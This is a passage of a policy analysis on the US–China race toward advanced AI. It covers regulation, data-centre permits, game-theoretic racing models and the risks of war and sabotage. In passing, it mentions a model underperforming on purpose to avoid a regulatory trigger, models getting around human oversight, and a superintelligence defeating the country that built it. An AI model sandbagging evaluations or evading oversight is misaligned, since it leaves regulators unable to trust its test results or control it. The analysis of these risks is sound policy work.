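| Chance of finishing within 60 months | 100% | 100% |

The autocracy does better in the six-month window and the democracy in the 18-month one. In the five-year window both have time to recover from a mistake, so money, talent and ideas would matter more than how quickly they decide. If the autocrat had a 90% chance of being right at the start, the democracy's advantage at 18 months would almost disappear. The autocracy's advantage at six months would disappear if the democracy had agreed on its plan in advance and could start within two weeks.

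OpenAI and Anthropic can change their research plans without a vote in Congress, and DeepSeek can normally do so without an order from Beijing, so government speed matters most for actions that only a government can take, such as reassigning chips, restricting exports or protecting a laboratory from spies. In a very short window, a democracy with the leading companies might therefore be first even if its government did nothing.

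The inference would be weaker if democracies committed as fast as autocracies when the signal was equally clear, because autocracies would then have no special advantage in a short window. Operation Warp Speed, which took four months to start, is slight evidence for this. The inference would also be weaker if autocracies corrected technical mistakes as quickly as democracies, because democracies would then lose their advantage in a window of a year or two. Researchers could test this by comparing how long each kind of government keeps funding chip or AI projects that have clearly failed.

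China's rise is the strongest evidence against a democratic advantage over longer periods. China has become a major source of new technology without becoming a democracy, and it has done so over four decades, long enough for weak credit, censorship and uncorrected mistakes to have held it back. Perhaps they did, and China would have grown even faster as a democracy. But if Chinese companies mastered advanced lithography or took the lead in frontier models while the country remained closed, it would be hard to argue that long races favour democracies.

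## How regulation changes who is first

The AI laws in force in December 2026 probably shorten the top American companies' lead by days, not months. Most of these laws regulate the release of a model, and a company can work on its next model while it prepares to release the last one. Rules that stopped training or blocked new data centres would reduce the lead much more.

### How a rule can cost time

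A regulation can delay a model's training or release, raise a company's costs, or limit the data it uses and the data centres it builds. It can also drive away researchers and investors. The table estimates how much each effect would shorten a seven-month American lead if Chinese companies faced no similar regulation. The compute estimates use the earlier rough figure of 3.25 months per doubling, so losing a fifth of American compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 1 month.

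| Effect of the rule | Example | Loss from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Delays release | A 30-day check before a model goes on sale | Almost none |
| Delays training | A 30-day stop before each new training run | Up to 1 month per run |
| Raises costs | Paperwork that costs as much as 1% of the company's compute | 1 to 2 days |
| Limits data | A duty to get permission from every copyright owner | Unknown, but possibly large |
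| Limits building | Permits so slow that the country has 20% less compute | 1 month |
| Drives away investors | 10% less money for compute | 2 weeks |

The effect of losing researchers is harder to measure in months. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can easily afford the fee. It would lose much more if Chinese-born researchers decided they had no secure future in the United States.

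Limits on data have so far cost American companies money but have not delayed them much. The Trump administration believes that training on copyrighted material is legal and wants to leave the question to the courts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A single 100-megawatt data centre brings in that much revenue in under eight months, by the Carnegie estimate. A court ruling that all training requires permission would be far more serious, because companies might have to remove material and train again, and Chinese companies might ignore the ruling.

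### A 30-day check before release or before training

The United States already has a voluntary 30-day check. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

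An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump put off signing that draft because he worried it would weaken the American lead over China (Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). The administration finished the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

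Suppose that an American company finishes a model today, that a Chinese company will match it in seven months, and that such a check delays the American release by a month. During that month, the American company's researchers can use the model and start training the next one. If the Chinese company works independently, the American company still gets the capability seven months earlier, although the public releases are only six months apart. If the Chinese company relies on distilling the released model, it also has to wait an extra month, and the American lead grows to eight months.

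Now suppose that all the company's work, including training its next model, stops while its last model is checked. Each check then takes a month off the company's lead, and the total loss depends on how often it trains a new model.

| Time to develop each model | Checks completed in 18 months | Lead after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 5 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 months |
| 2 months | 6 | 1 month |

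This is a worst case. In practice, researchers would keep running small experiments and preparing data during the check, so a 30-day stop in training might delay progress by only a week or two.

The check would delay a company more during an intelligence explosion if it also applied to the company's internal use of its models. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months. If each doubling required a new version, and researchers had to wait 30 days before using it, the nine checks would extend this to 26 months. A Chinese company on the same path, seven months behind but with no checks, would finish first, after 24 months. Letting the old version continue the research during each check would reduce the delay.

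Some governments might want that delay, because it would give them nine more months to respond. But the United States would stay ahead of China only if China had a similar rule or the American lead were longer than the total delay.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which includes every model near the frontier, they must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

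A company doesn't need approval before releasing a model in Europe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, a company normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. A large developer probably needs a team of lawyers and safety staff for this, but it does much of the testing anyway.

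In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

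Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic because the EU has postponed rules without fixing what Raposo sees as overregulation. The postponement helps companies that build hiring tools or medical devices, but does almost nothing for frontier developers.

European rules can delay a product's arrival in Europe without slowing the company that develops it. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't bring it to the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Google's researchers in California could keep working during the delay.

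### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 could have delayed training, because it would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they began training it.

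New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and model reports, so a company can use the same documents in both states.

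Neither state makes a company wait to release a model. The final text of the New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so a company can publish the report on release day. Giving outsiders access to a model counts as deployment, unless the access is for evaluating it. According to the law's opening findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

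The New York law covers internal use, which most AI rules neglect. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of these risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This could help officials notice a dangerous gain before the public sees the model. But the law doesn't require developers to report how much AI is speeding up research, which is what officials would most need to know.

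Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company could complete this paperwork without interrupting any research, even though the provision looks like a licence to develop AI.

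The other penalties are also small for these companies. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A 100-megawatt data centre brings in $3 million of revenue in about 11 hours. Avoiding bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than avoiding the fines.

The states do differ on reporting deadlines and audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York but 15 days in California, and that Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. A company could meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. The audits will take more staff time, though the company can keep training its models during an audit.

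### The attempt to override the states

The Trump administration argues that a patchwork of state laws threatens America's lead. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws they considered too burdensome. That effort had stalled by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

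The same article describes a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still have regulated its use. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. For a frontier developer, the bill could have been stricter than the state laws it would have replaced.

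Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. None of the bills had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

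State laws are therefore still in force in December 2026. Overriding them would save frontier developers some legal work but very little time, because the laws don't require developers to wait before training or releasing a model.

### China's registration and content rules

China does make developers wait to release AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot. To register, a company tests its model, submits the results and answers questions from regulators. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is content that threatens the socialist system. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those that it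 should.

Registration can take months. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company that had failed its first attempt and received no clear explanation. Even so, regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to add visible labels and hidden data to AI-generated content so that people and software can recognise it.

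China's rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese company can train and use a better model while it waits to release it. Some of the measured American lead could come from delayed releases, but the rules account for much less of the lead than the chip shortage does.

| Rule | Required wait before release | Covers internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Only partly |
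| California's SB 53 | None | Yes, through regular risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Yes, through regular risk summaries |
| Federal executive order | None, but up to 30 days if the company agrees | No |
| China's registration rules | Until registration, which can take months | No |

### How past rules affected technology companies

Regulation can seriously damage small technology companies. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American start-ups before and after GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals for European start-ups fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per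 deal fell by 39.6%.

Fewer new products appeared as well. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

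Companies also used less data and computing. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. The European companies reduced data storage by 26% and data processing by 15%, equivalent to the effect of a 20% rise in the cost of data.

These numbers are weak evidence about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A legal team that costs $5 million a year could ruin a start-up but is a tiny expense for a company that spends billions on compute. Frontier developers also depend less on personal data than advertisers and app makers do.

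Heavy regulation may help the largest companies by hurting their smaller competitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. The market for these services became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share, but most of the change had faded by the end of 2018.

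Research on French labour law found a smaller loss. French companies face many extra duties once they have 50 employees, so some avoid growing past 49. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, estimate that this reduces innovation in France by 5% to 6%. Companies just below the threshold gave up mostly small improvements rather than radical inventions. The frontier developers are already far above any such threshold, but a future competitor might not be.

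Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, a rare case in which the effect of a rule on AI has been measured. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, probably because many found ways around it. The block had no obvious effect on OpenAI's research. A release rule can therefore hurt a country that depends on foreign AI even when it hardly slows the developer.

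The United States already dominated search, social media and cloud computing in 2018, so European companies were behind before European regulation arrived. Smaller pools of venture capital and a divided market explain Europe's absence from the frontier at least as plausibly as regulation does. Regulation may still have made it harder for Europe to catch up.

### Permits and power connections

Permits for data centres could have more effect on who is first than all AI laws combined. A developer needs local approval for the site, and usually permits for water use and backup generators. It also needs a grid connection, which depends on both regulators and the network's physical capacity.

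Data centres face long waits for power in the most popular places. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years. In Europe's main hubs, including Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait is seven to ten years, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Grids for data centres* (2025). Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2022 and expected this to last until 2028. Developers can avoid some of these waits by building elsewhere, which is easier in the United States than in a small European country.

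Local opposition adds to the delay. By March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition. The issue has since become more political. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November 2026. Many winning candidates for state office had promised to act on data centres.

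The White House's plan therefore doesn't address the larger source of delay. It would block state rules on AI development, which delay the leading companies very little, but would let local authorities decide where companies can build data centres. Widespread local bans could easily slow American companies more than SB 53 does. Local control has a democratic justification, since residents live with the noise, the power lines and possibly higher electricity bills.

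Companies can sometimes build first and get the permit later. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI turned an old factory in Memphis into a data centre in 122 days. It powered the site partly with gas turbines that didn't yet have air-pollution permits, over the objections of residents and environmental groups. The county granted permits for 15 turbines in July 2025. Other companies might not take the same legal risk, and a court could order a site to stop operating.

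Few good figures exist for how long Chinese data centres wait for power, but China can build grid infrastructure much faster than the United States. American regulators and landowners took about 17 years to settle the route of SunZia, a power line of some 900 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, before construction began in 2023. China built the Changji–Guquan line, more than three times as long, in about three years. In 2024, China also added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, several times as much as the United States.

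China also regulates data centres. Large projects must pass an energy review, and since 2022 the government has steered them towards eight national hubs, several in western provinces with plenty of cheap power. Some officials still approved far too many projects. Caiwei Chen (2025), in MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, cited local reports that up to 80% of the newest computing capacity was idle. Many of the sites had the wrong chips or were too far from their customers. Fast permits therefore don't make up for China's shortage of good chips.

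Permit reform would do little within 18 months, but over five years it might be one of the most useful things a democracy could do.

### Could rules help the leader?

A security rule could protect a lead by preventing theft. Suppose that strict security slows an American company's research by 5% for 18 months, which delays it by 0.9 months. If China stole the company's best model, the whole seven-month lead could disappear. On average, the rule would save more of the lead than it used up if it reduced the chance of such a theft by more than 13 percentage points (0.9 / 7 ≈ 0.13).

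Existing rules aren't strict enough to do this reliably. The New York law requires companies to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but doesn't set a minimum standard. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. If Chinese spies copied the best American model without causing either, the company would not have to report it by that deadline. The EU's code of practice covers such thefts and allows five days to report a serious breach, but it focuses on defending models against criminals and insiders, who are much less capable than a powerful state's intelligence service.

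Rules could also prevent an accident that turns the public against AI. The American nuclear regulator approved no new reactors for construction between 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and 2012. The accident was only part of the reason, since orders were already falling because reactors had become so expensive. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, about a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Other robotaxi companies continued, which suggests that people don't always blame a whole industry for one company's accident.

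Opponents of regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to prevent theft and accidents, since either would be disastrous for them. This is only partly convincing, because a company pays for its own security, while the whole country shares the loss if China catches up. A company may also spend less on safety than the public would like in order to release a model before its competitors, especially when several companies are nearly level.

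A better objection is that governments can use the same powers badly. Segal warns that if the government politicises its relationship with AI companies or oversteps, it would slow innovation and damage international trust in American technology. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how this could happen. A security rule would probably help the lead if any company could meet it, but could damage the lead if it let officials favour obedient companies.

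### Preparing powers before anyone needs them

Because governments don't know how long they will have to respond, they have good reason to create legal powers now and use them only if certain conditions occur. Laws usually take too long to write once a response is needed. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than 18 months before it takes effect, according to the dates in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. The American executive order produced a testing framework in under three months, but the framework was voluntary.

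In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They want reporting requirements, secure channels for whistleblowers, staff who can test models, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and AI companies very little. They reject strict precautionary rules because these could drive development to countries with less oversight, and because nobody yet knows exactly what to regulate.

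Preparation still has drawbacks. Experienced engineers are expensive, and companies may resist sharing secrets with an agency that could leak them. An agency with nothing urgent to do may also lose its budget or invent work for itself. If advanced AI is decades away, some of the money will have been wasted. But these drawbacks are small compared with the loss if the government has little time to respond and nobody who understands the technology.

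Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could prepare stronger powers. It could limit how much a company's AI improves in a given period, make further development depend on adequate safety measures, or pause particular research workloads in data centres. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants a narrower power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. This power would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

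Stock exchanges already have an automatic power to stop trading. At most times of the trading day, American exchanges must stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. They did this four times in March 2020, without a debate in Congress, because they had agreed on the rule long before. The rule works well because everyone can see the index and nobody has to judge whether the fall is serious enough.

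AI has no equally reliable index. A government could use the share of research that AI completes by itself, but companies calculate this share and could change how they count. A test of research ability might be more objective, but a company could avoid the trigger by having its model underperform. Several measures together would be harder to manipulate, particularly if outside auditors could inspect the records. The trigger would also need to cover unreleased models.

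Officials would still have to decide what the trigger sets off. Automatically stopping American research could give China the lead, so it might be better to begin with inspections, tighter security and an emergency meeting with the companies. The law could then allow a pause only if officials found a specific danger or China agreed to pause too. Judges would need a fast procedure for hearing challenges, to avoid another case as long as Anthropic's.

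Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. A power to pause AI research could instead expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to renew it. If a president used it without good reason, the country would lose about a month of its lead.

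## How competitive pressure changes the pace and the lead

AI companies develop new models faster than many of their own researchers think wise, because each company expects its rivals to overtake it if it slows down alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (reprinted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

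Competitive pressure affects the lead as well as the pace. A company that rushes out a model lets foreign competitors distil it sooner, and one that puts off security work makes its unreleased models easier to steal. Either company may also end up with a model it can't safely use, and having to repair it would use up some of a seven-month lead. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

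A company in the lead also makes the others hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts this but thinks leading also helps Anthropic spread safer practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that its practices aren't nearly good enough to justify this.

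### A race between two countries

Two countries can end up racing even if both would be better off going slowly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this with a simple game. At the same time, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which leaves less effort for reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

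The first country to develop advanced AI gets a benefit A. The second gets a smaller benefit B from using the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, terrorists misusing it, or war.

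Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. If both countries are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − c = 88 − c. The table shows one country's expected result for each pair of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 70 | 52 − c |
| Country accelerates | 88 − c | 70 − c |

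Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With these numbers, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Suppose c is 10. Against a careful rival, a country gets 78 by accelerating and 70 by being careful. Against an accelerating rival, it gets 60 by accelerating and 42 by being careful. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 60 each, although they would have got 70 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't hold because each country gains by breaking it.

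If c is 30, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets only 58, so it prefers to stay careful. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it then gets 40 instead of 22. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The outcome is stable if both countries stay careful or if both accelerate.

With these numbers, a country does better by being careful if the chance that its rival is also careful exceeds 18/c. When c is 30, it needs to be 60% sure that its rival will be careful. When c is 180, meaning a disaster is much worse than coming second, 10% is enough. Inspections help by raising a country's confidence in its rival, and evidence of danger helps by lowering the confidence it needs.

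The game assumes that two racing countries create no more danger than one. A country that stays careful while its rival races therefore gives up a chance of winning without making anyone safer. If a second racing country increased the harm by more than 18 units, it would be better to stay careful even when the rival raced.

The two countries in the game are also identical, but in reality the United States is ahead of China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and uncertainty about the technology. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting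 when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, export controls can preserve an American lead but can't make China want to slow down.

### Restraint when advanced AI is close

Countries can revise their plans as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until somebody develops AGI. In each round, p is the chance that AGI does not arrive. While they wait, countries earn something from ordinary AI: C each if both are careful, or F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, being careful is stable when

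((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The left side is the temptation to accelerate, and the right side is what a country gives up in the meantime by doing so. Suppose c is 10 again, so the square bracket is 8, and that careful development earns 2 more per round, perhaps because accelerating is expensive. If the chance of AGI in the next round is 5%, the left side is about 0.4 and both countries stay careful. At 20%, the two sides are equal. At 50%, the left side is 8 and restraint breaks down. Ordinary earnings matter less compared with the prize as AGI gets closer.

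The threat of retaliation makes restraint last longer. Suppose each country is careful until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. If C is 3 and a country earns 1 per round whether it accelerates alone or with its rival, restraint now lasts until the chance of AGI in the next round reaches about 62%. But retaliation works only if a country notices that its rival has accelerated. A round is the time it takes to notice, so the slower the inspectors are, the more likely AGI is to arrive before anybody can retaliate. A short response window has the same effect.

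All of this reverses if the danger is large enough. When c is above 18, the bracket is negative, and countries become more willing to be careful as AGI approaches. How governments learn that advanced AI is close therefore matters. A scientific breakthrough would make the prize look bigger and encourage them to race, while a frightening accident might make them stop.

### Racing to the precipice

Another model concerns how careful the winner of a race would be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine n teams, each with a random skill level between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

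A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures hostility. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When each team makes its best choice given what the others do, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, s is μ/(ne).
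- If each team knows only its own skill, s is the winner's skill divided by (ne − e + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, s is the leader's margin over the second team, divided by e.

In each case s can't exceed 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by twice as much as a team gives up to be fully safe.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
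|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too. Teams without this knowledge behave as if they were average. Once they can compare themselves, the top two sometimes discover that they are nearly level, and the leader has to cut safety to stay in front.

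This need not contradict the case for inspections, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. A country is more likely to hurry if it knows that a rival is only weeks behind, but it can be careful if it knows that the rival is keeping its own promise to be careful. Ideally, inspections would reveal how each country develops AI without revealing how good its best model is, though this may be hard in practice.

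### Using a lead to buy time

The best safety argument for keeping a democratic lead is that the leader can use some of it to be careful. If the United States is seven months ahead of China, its companies could in principle stop development for six months to test their models and still be first. If the two countries were level, any pause would put China ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they set out other arguments for it. One is that advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Another is that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Amodei similarly thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human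 psychology. Today's models are capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

A seven-month lead may be too short for adequate safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose rivals know its position can be only as careful as its lead allows. At maximum hostility, a seven-month lead would leave time for 58% of full precautions if those took 12 months, and 12% if they took five years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead could provide. The project's plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

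A country's lead also differs from a company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it long before a Chinese company did. The American companies can use the country's lead for safety only if they slow down together, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to this without the government's help.

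### The case against racing

The strategic reasons for racing to superintelligence may also be reasons not to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) first accept the beliefs of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that these beliefs imply three dangers.

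One danger is war, since a rational rival would treat the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Another is loss of control. AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, and it would be both most decisive and hardest to control if its abilities grew very suddenly. The last danger is that whoever commanded the system would have enough power to escape the courts, the legislature and the voters, so a country that won the race as a democracy could cease to be one.

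Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only because it expects the other to. A small change to the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to illustrate the case for racing would produce this dilemma. In their table, which is a prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. But if a race is dangerous enough to lower both countries' payoffs by more than 1 whenever either races, a country that races alone gets less than 3, and mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both.

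Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they doubt that it is. They point out that each country influences the other's decision, so if the American government announces a race, China becomes more likely to race too.

This argument is strong against an all-out race but weaker against trying to stay ahead in general, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy. It also depends on verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to check. So far the two have been hard to tell apart, because companies develop their frontier models in the same kind of data centres that serve ordinary customers. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.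 The newspaper compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

### Sabotage and attack

A country that expects to lose may try to stop the winner. This is one of the few things it could do in a short response window, because it could damage a data centre in a day but couldn't build one in six months. It might hack a training run to corrupt it, send agents to cut a power line, or destroy the building with missiles. According to Katzke and Futerman, a racing country avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. A lead large enough to make a country feel safe may rule out the last condition by convincing its rivals that they can't win.

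Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether states would start a war over superintelligence. They see good reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over what its computers might be doing. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes so many of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

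An attack could change who is first without succeeding completely. If sabotage delayed the leader by eight months, a rival seven months behind would move ahead. But the leader could sabotage the rival too, and both might then be slower than a third country or a company whose data centres nobody had attacked.

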